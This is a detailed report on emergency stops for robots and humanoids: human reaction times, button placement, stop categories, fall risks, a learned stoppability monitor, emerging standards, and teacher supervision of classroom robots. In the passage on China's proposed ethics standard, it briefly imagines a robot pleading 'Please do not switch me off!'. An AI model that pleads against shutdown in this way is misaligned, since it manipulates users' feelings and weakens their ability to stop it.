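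Much of the disagreement is about whom the limit should protect. At 25 centimetres per second, an arm travels about 13 centimetres during Sugimoto's average reaction and about 36 during the slow one. Someone whose face is 25 centimetres away would be safe in the first case but not in the second.

Slow reactions matter in a care home. In his main experiment, Fukaya compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four aged 22 to 24. Each kept a hand on an industrial robot and pressed a button when it moved. The two groups were about equally fast when they had nothing else to do. When they also had to read out numbers from a screen, adding one to each digit, the older group took 0.44 seconds on average and the younger group 0.29. Reaction times varied more among the older people, and three of the nine were as fast as the younger group.

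Fukaya argues against relying on reaction tests to choose who works with a robot, because nobody stays alert indefinitely. In his preliminary tests, people reacted more slowly when they had to wait more than two minutes for the robot to move, even when watching it was their only task. A resident sitting near a delivery robot may go months before needing to stop it.

### How close people let robots come

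A person can stop a robot in time if it travels less than the gap between them before it halts. People often choose that gap themselves, and they can choose badly. In an experiment by Mitsuo Nagamachi, people stood as close to an approaching robot arm as they thought safe. The median distance was 19.5 centimetres when the arm moved at 46 centimetres per second, and only 1.3 centimetres when it moved at 14. That left them about 0.42 seconds to react to the fast arm and 0.09 seconds to react to the slow one, which is too short for anyone. A slow robot is safer only if people don't lose the extra reaction time by standing closer. Helander and Karwan, who also describe the experiment, caution that students in a university laboratory may have assumed that nothing there would hurt them.

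Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027), in *CALM*, measured how close people let a walking humanoid come. Their 41 participants, 27 of whom had never dealt directly with a robot, sat while a robot 1.18 metres tall walked towards them at 0.4 metres per second. They clicked a mouse to stop it at the closest distance they found comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four positions, and each person saw all four in both a narrow room and a wide one.

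| Arms | Reach in front of chest | Average stopping distance, narrow and wide room | Distance that 80% of people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 cm | 62 and 66 cm | 88 cm |
| Bent | 25 cm | 68 and 76 cm | 118 cm |
| Partly extended | 35 cm | 76 and 79 cm | 126 cm |
| Straight out | 45 cm | 98 and 98 cm | 147 cm |

Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair after the robot had come to a full stop. People stopped the robot 31 to 36 centimetres further away when its arms were straight out, but its hands reached 45 centimetres further forward, so they ended up 9 to 14 centimetres closer to the person than its chest did when its arms were down.

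The experiment measured comfort, not how fast anyone could stop a robot in an emergency, but the distances people accepted are worryingly short. With a reaction time of 1.42 seconds and the braking rate assumed above, a robot walking at 0.4 metres per second needs about 65 centimetres to stop. That is roughly the average distance people accepted when the robot's arms were down, and the person's knees take up much of it. If the robot failed to halt where it should, many of these people would have no room left.

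Most participants felt more constrained in the narrow room, but the researchers detected no difference in where participants stopped the robot. A care assistant may feel uneasy about a robot in a tight corridor but not keep any further away from it.

### Buttons that people can hit

Research on emergency stop buttons has mostly measured the last part of the reaction, moving the hand. In a 1986 experiment with stop buttons commonly found on machinery, people pressed an unguarded button faster than a guarded one and missed it less often. A mushroom-shaped button 3 inches (7.6 centimetres) across also did better than a flat one of 7/8 inch. A guard prevents accidental stops, but it gets in the way of a person who means to press the button.

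*Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989), published by the American workplace safety institute NIOSH, reports a more detailed test of stop buttons on teach pendants, the hand-held controllers that technicians use to program robots. The participants were 12 men aged 21 to 30 who had never programmed or maintained an industrial robot. They stood behind a barrier, held down a touch pad on the pendant and watched a robot work. When the robot moved erratically, they let go of the pad and hit the stop button, which was in one of ten positions and either half an inch or one inch across.

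The larger button was faster in all ten positions, by about 7% overall. Buttons on the front of the pendant were the fastest, at 0.110 to 0.121 seconds for the large size. The slowest combination, a small button on the left side, took 0.169 seconds. According to Collins, the front buttons were faster because the hand could move to them in one direction, whereas it had to change direction to reach the sides or the top. He recommends putting the stop button on the same surface as the other keys. A Korean experiment, *A Study on the Optimum Design Parameters for Robot Teach Pendant* (1990), tested four positions and three sizes and found that a button 1.5 inches across at the upper centre was fastest.

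The gap between Collins's best and worst buttons is about 0.06 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 1.5 centimetres, which could determine whether it touches a technician's face. A delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 6 centimetres. Collins's timer started only when the hand left the pad, so his figures exclude the time spent perceiving and deciding. His participants had also practised 20 stops and had the pendant in their hands, so someone using an unfamiliar button would take longer.

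The position of the person's hand affects response time more than the exact position of the button. In Fukaya's preliminary tests, people who kept a hand on the button responded in 0.39 seconds, compared with 0.72 when the hand was elsewhere. When they were also reading, the times were 0.61 and 0.92 seconds. Keeping a hand on the button therefore saved about 0.3 seconds, five times the gap between Collins's best and worst buttons. However, people carrying plates or dressing a patient can't keep a hand on a button.

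### Reaching a button on the robot

Many robots have their stop button on their bodies. Pepper, a humanoid, has its button on its back just below the neck (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, 2026, *Equanimity in HRI*). TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, has one on its base.

The position of Pepper's stop button makes some sense, because a child playing with the robot's hands is unlikely to press it by accident and an adult standing behind the robot can reach it easily. But people usually face a humanoid when interacting with it. To stop Pepper from the front, they have to reach past its moving arms or walk round behind it, and Pepper may turn to follow them. They also have to know the button is there, since they can't see it from the front. The position of TIAGo's button keeps a person's hand away from the upper part of the arm, but they have to bend down beside the robot, which puts their head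 nearer the arm.

Fukaya put the stop button on the robot's arm, where the person's hand rested. He hoped that a runaway arm moving towards the person would press the button against their hand and stop the robot, even if they weren't paying attention. People responded slightly faster than with a button held in the hand. But the arm's movement did not press the button, because people rested their hands on the arm instead of holding them stiffly in the air. They felt the arm move and then pressed the button with a finger. One participant complained that keeping a hand on the button was tiring.

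The best place for a stop button also depends on how quickly the robot stops. Ikeda and Suzuki (2015), in *Measurement of Overall Stopping Performance with Emergency Stop Operation Characteristics for Robots*, propose measuring the person's movement towards the control and the robot's stopping performance together. A button close to a robot that stops slowly may be useless, because the arm can still reach the person after they press the button.

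### Buttons, switches, apps and voice

Stop controls that aren't on the robot spare the person from approaching it, but each kind can fail in its own way.

| Control | What the person does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | Reaches the robot and presses | Moving arms block the way, or the robot drives off |
| Wireless button | Presses a button they carry or that hangs on a wall | The battery is flat, the signal drops, the button is in a drawer or belongs to another robot |
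| Hold-to-run switch | Lets go | Nobody is free to hold it, or a frightened person grips harder |
| App | Finds the phone, opens the app and presses | The phone is locked or elsewhere, the connection drops, the app asks for confirmation |
| Voice or gesture | Says "stop" or raises a hand | The room is noisy, the robot is facing away, the software misunderstands |

A hold-to-run switch, also called a dead-man switch, stops the robot when the person lets go, which removes most of the hand movement. A frightened person may grip harder instead, so some industrial controllers also stop the robot when someone squeezes the switch hard. Someone has to hold the switch the whole time, so it suits a robot that an employee drives or supervises closely, such as a dancing humanoid, but not a delivery robot meant to free a waiter for other work.

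Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024) chose a hold-to-run control when they drove two robotic rubbish bins around public squares in New York. The motors stayed idle unless the hidden operator held down a button on a game controller. In *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, they explain that a physical button makes little sense on a robot that moves around.

Even so, this control failed in early testing. If a robot went out of radio range just before the stop command arrived, its motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received, and letting go of the button had no effect. The team added a watchdog, a timer on the motor controller that cuts the motors when no signal arrives for one second. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel a metre in that time, plus its braking distance. A wirelessly controlled robot should need a steady signal to keep moving,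 so that losing the connection stops it.

Bu and colleagues also recommend labelling the controllers when the robots look identical. They were thinking of repairs, but the advice applies equally to a restaurant with three identical robots and three identical remotes.

Voice is the quickest control to reach, since a person carrying a tray can still shout, but Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya note that voice interfaces are often unreliable. The robot in *VITA-E* obeyed all 30 spoken emergency stops, though 30 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly one in ten. A gesture works only if the robot's camera can see it, which is less likely with a narrow field of view like Pepper's.

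Machine Design's *Designing with E-Stop Switches* says that international standards require an emergency stop to respond to a single human action on a hand-operated control and to work at all times. Neither an app with a confirmation screen nor a spoken command meets these requirements. Both can be useful extras, but a robot with only these controls has no emergency stop in this sense.

### Why robots need several stop controls

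If two controls each fail one time in ten and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. An app and a wireless button on the same Wi-Fi network don't fail independently, because one dropped connection disables both. The person using the controls may also be a shared weakness, because no control helps if nobody notices that the robot is about to hit someone.

Designers can give a robot several stop controls that fail for different reasons. MammoBot, a breast-screening research prototype from York in England, uses two arms to support patients who can't keep the position an X-ray requires. The radiographer can't hold them because of the radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to stop the robot: saying "stop", using the operator's interface, and pressing a hardware emergency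 stop that works independently of the other two.

The patient, whose arms are resting on the robot, may be unable to press anything, but she can speak. If the robot mishears her, the radiographer can stop it through the interface, and the hardware stop cuts power to the motors even if the software has crashed. Patients have little chance to learn these ways of stopping the robot, since a woman might encounter it only once every three years.

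The team worked through the procedure with clinicians, engineers and patient representatives to find what could go wrong. Many of the hazards they identified came from people acting too early or misreading what the robot was doing, while every component was working properly. They therefore added rules that don't depend on anyone pressing a stop control. For example, the arms can't move until the system has confirmed the patient's posture. The analysis predicts errors from the design, so it can't show how often real patients would make them or whether the three controls are enough.

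In *The Construction of Man-Machine Interface for Remote Control Robot*, Sugimoto and Ikeda (1988) assumed that an operator will inevitably make mistakes. They proposed putting the main interlock, which blocks unsafe movement, on the robot itself, with a supplementary interlock as backup.

Extra controls can also slow people down if they have to choose between them or remember which robot has which. Helander and Karwan visited a factory where two versions of the same manufacturer's robot did similar work but had very different hand-held controllers. The operators found this confusing even though they used the robots every day. It would be harder for restaurant staff who have robots from two companies and may never have used either controller.

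### Who should hold the button?

If a stop button is wireless or on a long cable, someone has to decide who holds it. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which professional dancers, some of whom wore prostheses, improvised with two robot arms. One dancer moved the first arm by hand, and the second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. Each robot had a person whose only job was to watch and press its emergency stop if something went wrong.

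In one session a dancer deliberately turned her back on the arm and crouched beneath it. The arm touched her back, and she ducked. The person holding the stop button looked distressed and kept a hand over it but didn't press it. She later said she knew the dancer's provocative style and trusted her judgement. The dancer described it as one of the nicest moments she had had with the robot. Someone who knew robots but not this dancer would probably have stopped the arm.

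Another session was more dangerous. The team played back a recorded movement on the wrong robot arm, which stood in a tighter space, while a dancer was leaning back on cushions without her prostheses. Everyone grew uneasy for about ten seconds, but nobody spoke. The person holding the stop button watched the arm move, the dancer drew in her own arms, and the person running the software made a worried noise and stood up. The robot arm then changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. About two seconds later, the person holding the stop button pressed it.

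She was watching closely with her hand already over the button, so most of that delay must have come from deciding to press it rather than from perceiving or moving. The times come from a video of a single incident, but two seconds is longer than Sugimoto's slow reaction of 1.42 seconds. If she had pressed the button when people in the room first became uneasy, the arm would have stopped before it turned towards the dancer.

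She was also unsure whether she had pressed the button properly, and Benford and colleagues suggest practising beforehand to get the feel of it. Many people had trouble with NAO's button even when the robot was sitting still.

The team discussed whether an expert in robotics or an expert in dance should hold the stop button, but did not reach an answer. A roboticist may notice sooner that the arm is playing the wrong recording, while a dancer may notice sooner that a colleague can't get out of the way. In a restaurant, the employee who starts the dance could use a hold-to-run switch, so that the same person can also stop the robot. She should have no other tasks while the robot moves, because someone who is also taking orders will look away.

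The person nearest the robot needs a stop control even when someone else is assigned to hold one, because people judge danger differently depending on where they stand. One member of the team said the people in the room would all have had "different stopping points". If any of them can stop the robot, it will stop at the most cautious person's limit. This means more interruptions, which would have spoiled the dance but would be a minor drawback in a care home.

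When the person holding the stop button finally pressed it, the arm lost power and froze with a loud clunk. The other robot, which had its own button held by a different person, kept moving. Anyone who works beside more than one robot needs to know which one each button stops.

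## What happens after the stop is pressed?

The effect of a stop depends on whether the motors keep their power and what the robot was using it for. The robot arm in the dance workshop froze when it lost power, while AgiBot's X2 goes limp and collapses.

### Three kinds of stop

EN 60204-1, a European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories.

A Category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a Siemens reference design for factory machines in which two heavy-duty switches, called contactors, disconnect the motors. The machine then coasts or brakes to a stop, and no component has to keep working to keep it stopped. The app for the RBQ, a legged robot, has an "Emergency" button that also cuts power to all the motors, according to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*.

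In a Category 1 stop, the robot comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. Doosan's robot arms do this by default when someone presses the emergency stop, a setting that Doosan Robotics' *Emergency Stop* calls "Safe Stop 1".

A Category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. The Unitree G1 humanoid in the Siemens light-curtain cell seems to make this kind of stop, because it halts and then uses its motors to keep standing. The engineers who built the cell tentatively compare its stop to Category 1, but they have not established whether or when the robot cuts its own power. If it never does, Category 2 is the better fit.

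| Category | Motor power | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | RBQ, using the app's button | The robot drops, slides or falls |
| 1 | Cut after a controlled halt | Doosan arm, default setting | The control system fails during the halt |
| 2 | Stays on | Unitree G1 in the Siemens cell (provisional) | The control system fails at any time until someone cuts the power |

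People can't tell from looking at a red button which category of stop it triggers. The RBQ has two emergency controls. The one in the app cuts the power, while the push button on the robot's back puts the joints into a state of "high damping", in which they resist being pushed but don't respond to commands, and the robot may sink to the floor. Rainbow Robotics tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors. The flat-ground figure is twice the braking distance assumed for the delivery robot in the previous section's table.

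### Why the emergency stop is only a backup

Doosan tells its customers to use the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and not as a safeguard, which is also the position in ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops. Reliability figures for the Siemens reference design help show why. The estimated rates of dangerous failure for the three parts of its emergency stop (the button and its wiring, the safety controller, and the contactors) add up to 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 15,500 years of continuous operation.

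The reliability calculation starts when somebody presses the button, so it leaves out everything the person has to do first, which is far less reliable than the electronics. Making the electronics ten times more reliable would not help with the failures that customers in the mock restaurant let pass without pressing the button.

An emergency stop also works only after the hazard has begun. Safe design reduces the hazard itself, for instance by making the robot slower, lighter or weaker. Brad Porter, who runs the robot maker Cobot, gave an example in a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in July 2026. His company's wheeled robots push carts in hospitals at walking speed and have no crushing grip, so a nurse who is slow to stop one will probably just be bumped.

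Someone who has pressed an emergency stop may lean over the robot to free a trapped sleeve or pick up broken plates. If the robot could restart by itself, it could do so while that person was within its reach. The stop therefore has to latch, meaning it stays in force until somebody deliberately resets it. ISO 13850 and EN 60204-1 both rule out automatic restarts. In the Siemens cell, releasing the button does not restart the robot, because the operator must also acknowledge the stop on a screen.

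The RBQ's recovery procedure is to twist the button clockwise to release it, restore the robot's posture, and find and fix the cause of the stop before operating the robot again. An untrained person would do better to find the cause first, because restoring the posture makes the robot stand up. If someone pressed the stop because the robot's leg had caught on a chair, standing up could drag the chair along.

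### When cutting the power makes things worse

A machine is "fail-passive" if it becomes harmless when it loses power. Machinery safety standards assume that machines are fail-passive, which is generally true of robot arms bolted to the floor and of wheeled carts, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over. The Siemens engineers call this mismatch the fail-passive gap.

Humanoids are getting heavier, and some now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Makers interviewed for the same report said they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid.

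Some companies avoid the problem by building robots without legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts long arms on a wheeled base that also holds the heavy battery. Neura Robotics in Germany has kept legs on its 80-kilogram 4NE1. Its founder, David Reger, says that a 4NE1 with a failed knee will try to recover its balance and, if it can't, will collapse onto itself like an imploding building. That should protect a person standing two metres away, but not a toddler holding the robot's leg. Reger was describing the design, and the report gives no test results.

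A legged robot can also keep moving after it has lost power. The RBQ's legs do not lock when the motors go off, so it may slide or roll on a slope, stairs or a slippery floor. Rainbow Robotics tells users to check the floor and the robot's posture before approaching from a safe direction. This is sensible advice for someone using the app, but anyone who has just pressed the button on the robot's back is already standing beside it.

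The robot can instead run a program that keeps its balance while it halts. Stopping harder is not always safer, because an abrupt halt can tip the robot over. If a humanoid has both feet on the ground when the stop is pressed, it can slow down quickly, but if it is in the middle of a step, it usually has to put its foot down first. Once it has halted, it must keep balancing, so a software fault or a failed sensor could make it fall on the person who has come to see what was wrong.

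### Predicting whether a humanoid can stop safely

If a balanced stop works from only some positions, it would help to know which ones before anyone presses the button. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict this for a Unitree G1. The robot had to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another spot and put it down. Its emergency stop was a separate control program, the fallback controller, that brought it to a stable stance with both feet on the ground and its arms raised beside its body.

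They defined stoppability as a probability:

V(x) = the chance that a stop triggered in state x ends in the stable stance within a time limit, with no fall, collision or overstretched joint on the way

The state x includes the robot's position and joint angles. A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at or above a chosen threshold. Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot this complicated, so the researchers estimated it in five steps.

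1. They recorded the robot doing its job normally, in 40 runs on the real machine and others in simulation.
2. They picked moments from the recordings, put a simulated robot into exactly the same state, and triggered the stop. If the simulated robot reached the stable stance without incident, they labelled the moment safe, and otherwise unsafe.
3. They trained the network to predict the label from the robot's state.
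4. They checked where the network made its worst mistakes, took many more moments from those parts of the job, labelled them in the same way and trained the network again. They repeated this up to 17 times in the simulation experiments.
5. The finished network can then watch the robot as it works and trigger the fallback controller by itself when a safe stop is becoming doubtful.

The fourth step, which concentrates sampling on the hard parts, saves a lot of simulation. When the researchers sampled evenly from 54 runs, they needed 12,564 labelled moments, and the network then recognised 89.2% of the unsafe ones. With the fourth step, they needed 7,339 moments from the same number of runs, and the network recognised 87.9%.

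The number of moments labelled unsafe is more worrying than the network's mistakes. For about 28% of the evenly sampled moments in simulation, and 35% of those in recordings from the real robot, the simulator predicted that pressing the emergency stop would lead to a fall or a collision. Most of these failures were collisions. The fallback controller had no information about the robot's surroundings, so the robot typically stood still and struck something as it moved its arms into the "safe" position. If a waiter pressed stop because a robot was leaning over a table, its arms could hit the glasses in the same way as they rose.

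The network's threshold sets the balance between missed dangers and false alarms, a trade-off that a person with a stop button also faces. In the simulation results, a lower threshold is stricter.

| Threshold | Unsafe moments recognised | Safe moments recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| 0.51 | 96.5% | 88.3% |
| 0.53 | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| 0.57 | 81.5% | 98.9% |

Suppose 28 of every 100 moments are unsafe. At the strictest setting, the network would flag nearly all 28, along with about 27 of the 72 safe ones, which is more than half of the robot's working time. The alarms would also cluster at a bad time, because the danger peaked when the robot was picking up or putting down the object, which is its job. A better fallback controller, for example one that holds the arms in place when there is a table in front of the robot, would probably help more than a better predictor. Sun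 and colleagues propose using the network's results to improve the controller in this way.

On five new runs by the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of unsafe moments and 70.0% of safe ones. The labels came from simulated stops, so this test measures how well the network's predictions match the simulator's results for a real robot's states, not whether a real G1 would have stayed upright. When the floor had more friction than in training, the share of unsafe moments the network recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the braking robot tended to trip over its own feet. Friction can vary within one building, such as a restaurant with a tiled kitchen and a carpeted dining room.

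The researchers argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, the second of the "safety integrity levels" that engineers use to grade safety systems. That claim goes too far, because the figure comes from simulation and from the setting that raised false alarms on 38% of safe moments. The later Siemens feasibility study, which shares three authors with this work, describes such a network's output as a probabilistic confidence, not a certifiable guarantee.

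### How much of a humanoid's stop can engineers certify?

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a safety system built as far as possible from certified parts, to find out exactly where certification fails. A light curtain and an emergency stop button feed a safety controller, which sends the stop command to the G1 robot over a wireless link designed for safety messages. Engineers can assess everything up to the robot with established methods.

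The command then reaches an ordinary computer on the robot, which passes it to the software that controls walking and balance. Nobody has measured how often the computer or the software fails dangerously, so the system as a whole has no reliability figure. The reference design uses contactors at this point instead, and their failure rate is well known. The humanoid can't use them because it needs power to stay upright.

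The team also timed each stage of a stop, using a mixture of specifications, settings and measurements.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Signal enters the safety controller | 4 to 10 ms |
| Controller decides | 15 to 40 ms |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30 to 39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms |
| Robot's computer processes it | 5 to 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300 to 1,000 ms |

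The robot's own halt takes up most of the time after the stop is pressed. The study gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, but that appears to use the ordinary wireless delay. With the 192-millisecond limit instead, the stages add up to about 1.27 seconds.

These times determine how far the light curtain has to be from the robot. The usual formula is

S = K·T + C

where K is the speed at which a person approaches (the relevant standard, ISO 13855, uses 1.6 metres per second for walking), T is the total time to stop, and C allows for a hand reaching through the curtain before the beams register it. With T at 1.1 seconds, K·T alone is about 1.8 metres, and at 1.27 seconds it is about 2 metres. The whole cell measures 3 metres by 1.5. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which makes the gap close faster. Few restaurants could keep every diner 2 metres from a humanoid, so one that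 works among tables would need to be harmless on contact, or nearly so.

When a person does the detecting, the slow reaction time of 1.42 seconds from Sugimoto plus 1.1 seconds for the machine comes to about 2.5 seconds. A humanoid walking at 0.4 metres per second would cover up to a metre in that time, which is farther than the roughly 65 centimetres to which participants in *CALM* let one approach on average.

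The study reports one set of trials on the complete system, in which the engineers interrupted the wireless connection in four ways, three times each, while the robot was moving. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in five. The engineers also planned to press the emergency stop and break the light curtain while the robot was walking and handling objects, but left those results for a follow-up study. So there are timings for the parts of a humanoid's emergency stop, but no count yet of how often the robot stays standing after one.

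### Pinned to the floor in Beijing

A humanoid robot also reportedly lost its connection at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*, its remote control failed during a demonstration, and it fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs. Several engineers tried to restrain it and seemed unable to turn it off straight away.

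Other news reports broadly support this account. Russian agency RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) relays a Chinese portal's report that a visitor filmed the robot rolling on the floor while staff at its stand tried and failed to calm it. Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti* also attributes the episode to a remote control that stopped working, and describes a second humanoid at the same event that ran too fast, could not stop or turn, and crashed into a barrier.

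An opinion column in Mint claims that staff had to pin the robot down to switch it off. The other accounts are consistent with this but don't confirm it. The lost connection is also less certain than it might seem from the number of reports, because they rely on the same footage and perhaps the same social media posts. None of these reports names the robot's maker or includes an explanation from the company.

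If the connection did fail, the engineers may have lost the emergency stop as well, if it used the same radio link as the remote. The robot may also have had a stop button on its body that nobody could reach safely while its limbs were moving. If the button was on its back, as Pepper's is, the robot was lying on it. The people at the stand were presumably specialists, so a lack of training is a less likely explanation here than it was in Cupertino.

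The incident also shows why a humanoid needs more than one kind of stop. A standing robot that loses its connection should keep its balance, as the G1 did in the Siemens trials. A robot already on the floor can't fall any further, so cutting its power is the safest thing to do. Trying to balance there is pointless and may make the robot thrash, although no report establishes that this happened in Beijing. Rainbow Robotics lists a detected fall among the events that can make the RBQ stop by itself or cut its motor power, a feature that would remove the need for anyone to hold a fallen robot down.

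### What the rules require as of December 2026

No safety standard yet covers how a balancing humanoid should stop, though ISO 13850 and EN 60204-1 apply to emergency stops on machinery in general. The X2's three-button combination would probably not meet the international requirement, described in Machine Design, that a single human action trigger the stop.

ISO 10218 (revised in 2025), the main standard for industrial robots, assumes that a robot is safe once it has stopped. So does its companion document, ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that share a workspace with people. An ISO panel is examining what happens when a humanoid loses stability, and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, which have lagged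 behind the technology.

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice that invites comments from 3 to 9 December. These are proposals to begin drafting, so none of the standards is close to being in force. Each would have 18 months for development, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), which cites RIA Novosti. Even if the ministry approved all nine proposals immediately, the standards would be due at about the same time as the ISO standard.

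Most of the press coverage has been about the proposed ethics standard, which would require a switch that turns off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. The switch would not stop the robot from moving. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standard would also bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence and make them identify themselves as robots for as long as they are on. These rules could still affect whether people stop a robot. A robot that begs "Please do not switch me off!" plays on its user's feelings, and the ban on encouraging dependence might cover such pleas, depending on its wording, although none of the reported requirements mentions them.

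The other eight proposals are more likely to deal with stop controls. They cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and the management of the whole machine. Rules on what happens when somebody presses the stop would fit best under mechanical or electrical safety. The data-recording standard could also help if it required robots to log every stop and its cause. With such logs, investigators in Cupertino and Beijing would have had more evidence than a video. AgiBot, which apparently made the Cupertino robot, is helping to draft the ethics standard, along with Unitree and UBTech.

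The nine proposals are part of a larger programme. In August the ministry published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Until some of these standards or the ISO standard takes effect, a restaurant owner has to ask the manufacturer whether a humanoid will stand, sit or fall when somebody presses stop, and would be wise to ask for a demonstration.

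## What happens when teachers are in charge of robots in class?

A teacher with a robot in the classroom has to watch both the robot and perhaps 25 children, and a school would presumably expect her to stop or redirect the robot. In most research on school robots, someone other than the teacher has had that responsibility.

### Who holds the controls

Maure and Bruno (2025), in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, reviewed 70 studies of robots that help people mainly by interacting with them, for example by leading an exercise or asking quiz questions. Where a person operated the robot, the operator was a researcher in 40.9% of cases, one of the robot's intended users in 36.4%, and a professional from the field in 22.7%. The professionals included therapists, hotel staff and police officers, but nobody from education.

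These percentages cover only the 22 studies in which people operated the robot, not the 48 in which it ran by itself. Researchers operated it in nine studies, users in eight and professionals in five, so professionals operated it in about 7% of all 70 studies.

The finding about teachers is based on even fewer cases. Nineteen of the 70 studies concerned education, so a proportional share of the 22 operated robots would be about six. Even if teachers ran one in five such robots, there would be about a one-in-four chance that a sample of six included none run by a teacher.

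The way Maure and Bruno sorted the studies may also have missed some teachers. They treated a function as the robot's own if a person could take it over but didn't have to, so a teacher with a stop button beside a self-running robot would not be counted as an operator. They counted academics as researchers, although they note that some could also be classed as professionals in education. They searched only conference papers from January 2019 to July 2023, and most of the school studies described below appeared in journals.

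The review therefore can't show that teachers are unable to control robots, or even that they rarely do. It does show that a successful trial in a school may not be evidence of what a teacher can do with the robot. About four fifths of the education studies took place outside the laboratory, but a researcher can still control the robot in a real classroom. Maure and Bruno quote the researchers who first defined this type of robot and hoped that existing caregivers could start, stop and configure it without much training.

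Teachers can also lose sight of a robot that nobody is operating. In *Lessons From Teachers on Performing HRI Studies with Young Children in Schools*, Kory Westlund, Gordon and colleagues put a self-running robot in three preschool classrooms near Boston for two months. It played a Spanish-learning game one-on-one with 34 children aged three to five, for about ten minutes a session. The teachers saw a demonstration but never dealt with the robot themselves. It sat in a corner behind movable barriers, and the children heard it through headphones, as one of the teachers had suggested.

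Several teachers were pleasantly surprised that the robot didn't disrupt the class, but several also wanted to be more involved. One told the researchers, "I expected to see more of it." The barriers and headphones kept the room calm, but they would have made it hard for a teacher to notice if the robot said something odd. A school that buys such a robot to free the teacher for other children will face the same trade-off.

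### Correcting the child instead of the robot

The most detailed record of what goes wrong comes from two Swedish primary schools. Serholt, Pareto and colleagues (2020), in *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction*, had children teach an adding game to Pepper, the humanoid with the narrow field of view. Pepper ran by itself and asked questions about the game. The trial lasted two days at each school and involved two classes there. Children took turns to play in groups of three or four, and each group had 30 minutes with the robot.

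The researchers analysed video of nine groups, with 33 children in all. In 3 hours and 15 minutes they counted 156 times when the robot caused trouble, or one every 75 seconds on average, and all but one of the children were affected.

| What the robot did | Occasions | Share of children affected |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no spoken reply | 83 | 70% |
| Made an irrelevant remark | 28 | 55% |
| Interrupted the child | 21 | 42% |
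| Seemed to dismiss the child, for example by turning its back | 15 | 18% |
| Missed its turn in the game | 9 | 18% |

At that rate, a teacher with three such robots running at once would face a new problem about every 25 seconds. More than half of the problems are missing replies, and better speech recognition would probably prevent many of these.

Two adults helped the children, and neither was their class teacher. One was a researcher who organised the group and was also a licensed teacher with 15 years' experience. The other, the experimenter, looked after the game and the equipment. When the robot failed, they mostly told the child what to say or where to stand. They rarely did anything to the robot, although the experimenter turned it round by hand a few times when it had its back to a child.

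In one exchange, a boy answered Pepper's question with "To get 10." Pepper nodded but said nothing. The experimenter told him to repeat it, and he did so closer to the robot, without success. She then told him to stand where Pepper could see him, and he said it a third time, on tiptoe and laughing. Pepper said they should leave the question. The exchange took 23 seconds, and the experimenter, who knew the robot well, could not get it to register the boy's answer.

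Serholt and colleagues think that the adults' help may have prevented worse problems. Serholt's 2017 thesis, *Child–Robot Interaction in Education*, describes an earlier three-month trial of a different robot tutor at a Swedish school, in which children's interactions with the robot often broke down. In a separate experiment for the thesis, comparing a robot with a teacher, children were willing to follow the robot's instructions but did not turn to it for help as they did to the teacher. A confused child therefore needs a person nearby, and Serholt and colleagues conclude from the research so far that children should not be alone with such robots.

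In a later study from the same project, *Teaching in a collaborative mathematic learning activity*, Ekström, Pareto and Ljungblad (2024) put a real sixth-grade maths teacher in charge. They filmed her in 20 sessions of about 25 minutes, spread over four days in two weeks. In ten sessions one of her pupils taught Pepper a maths game, and in the other ten the same pupils taught a younger child. She had no instructions on how to act. She had only one or two children with her at a time, so she was not running a full lesson.

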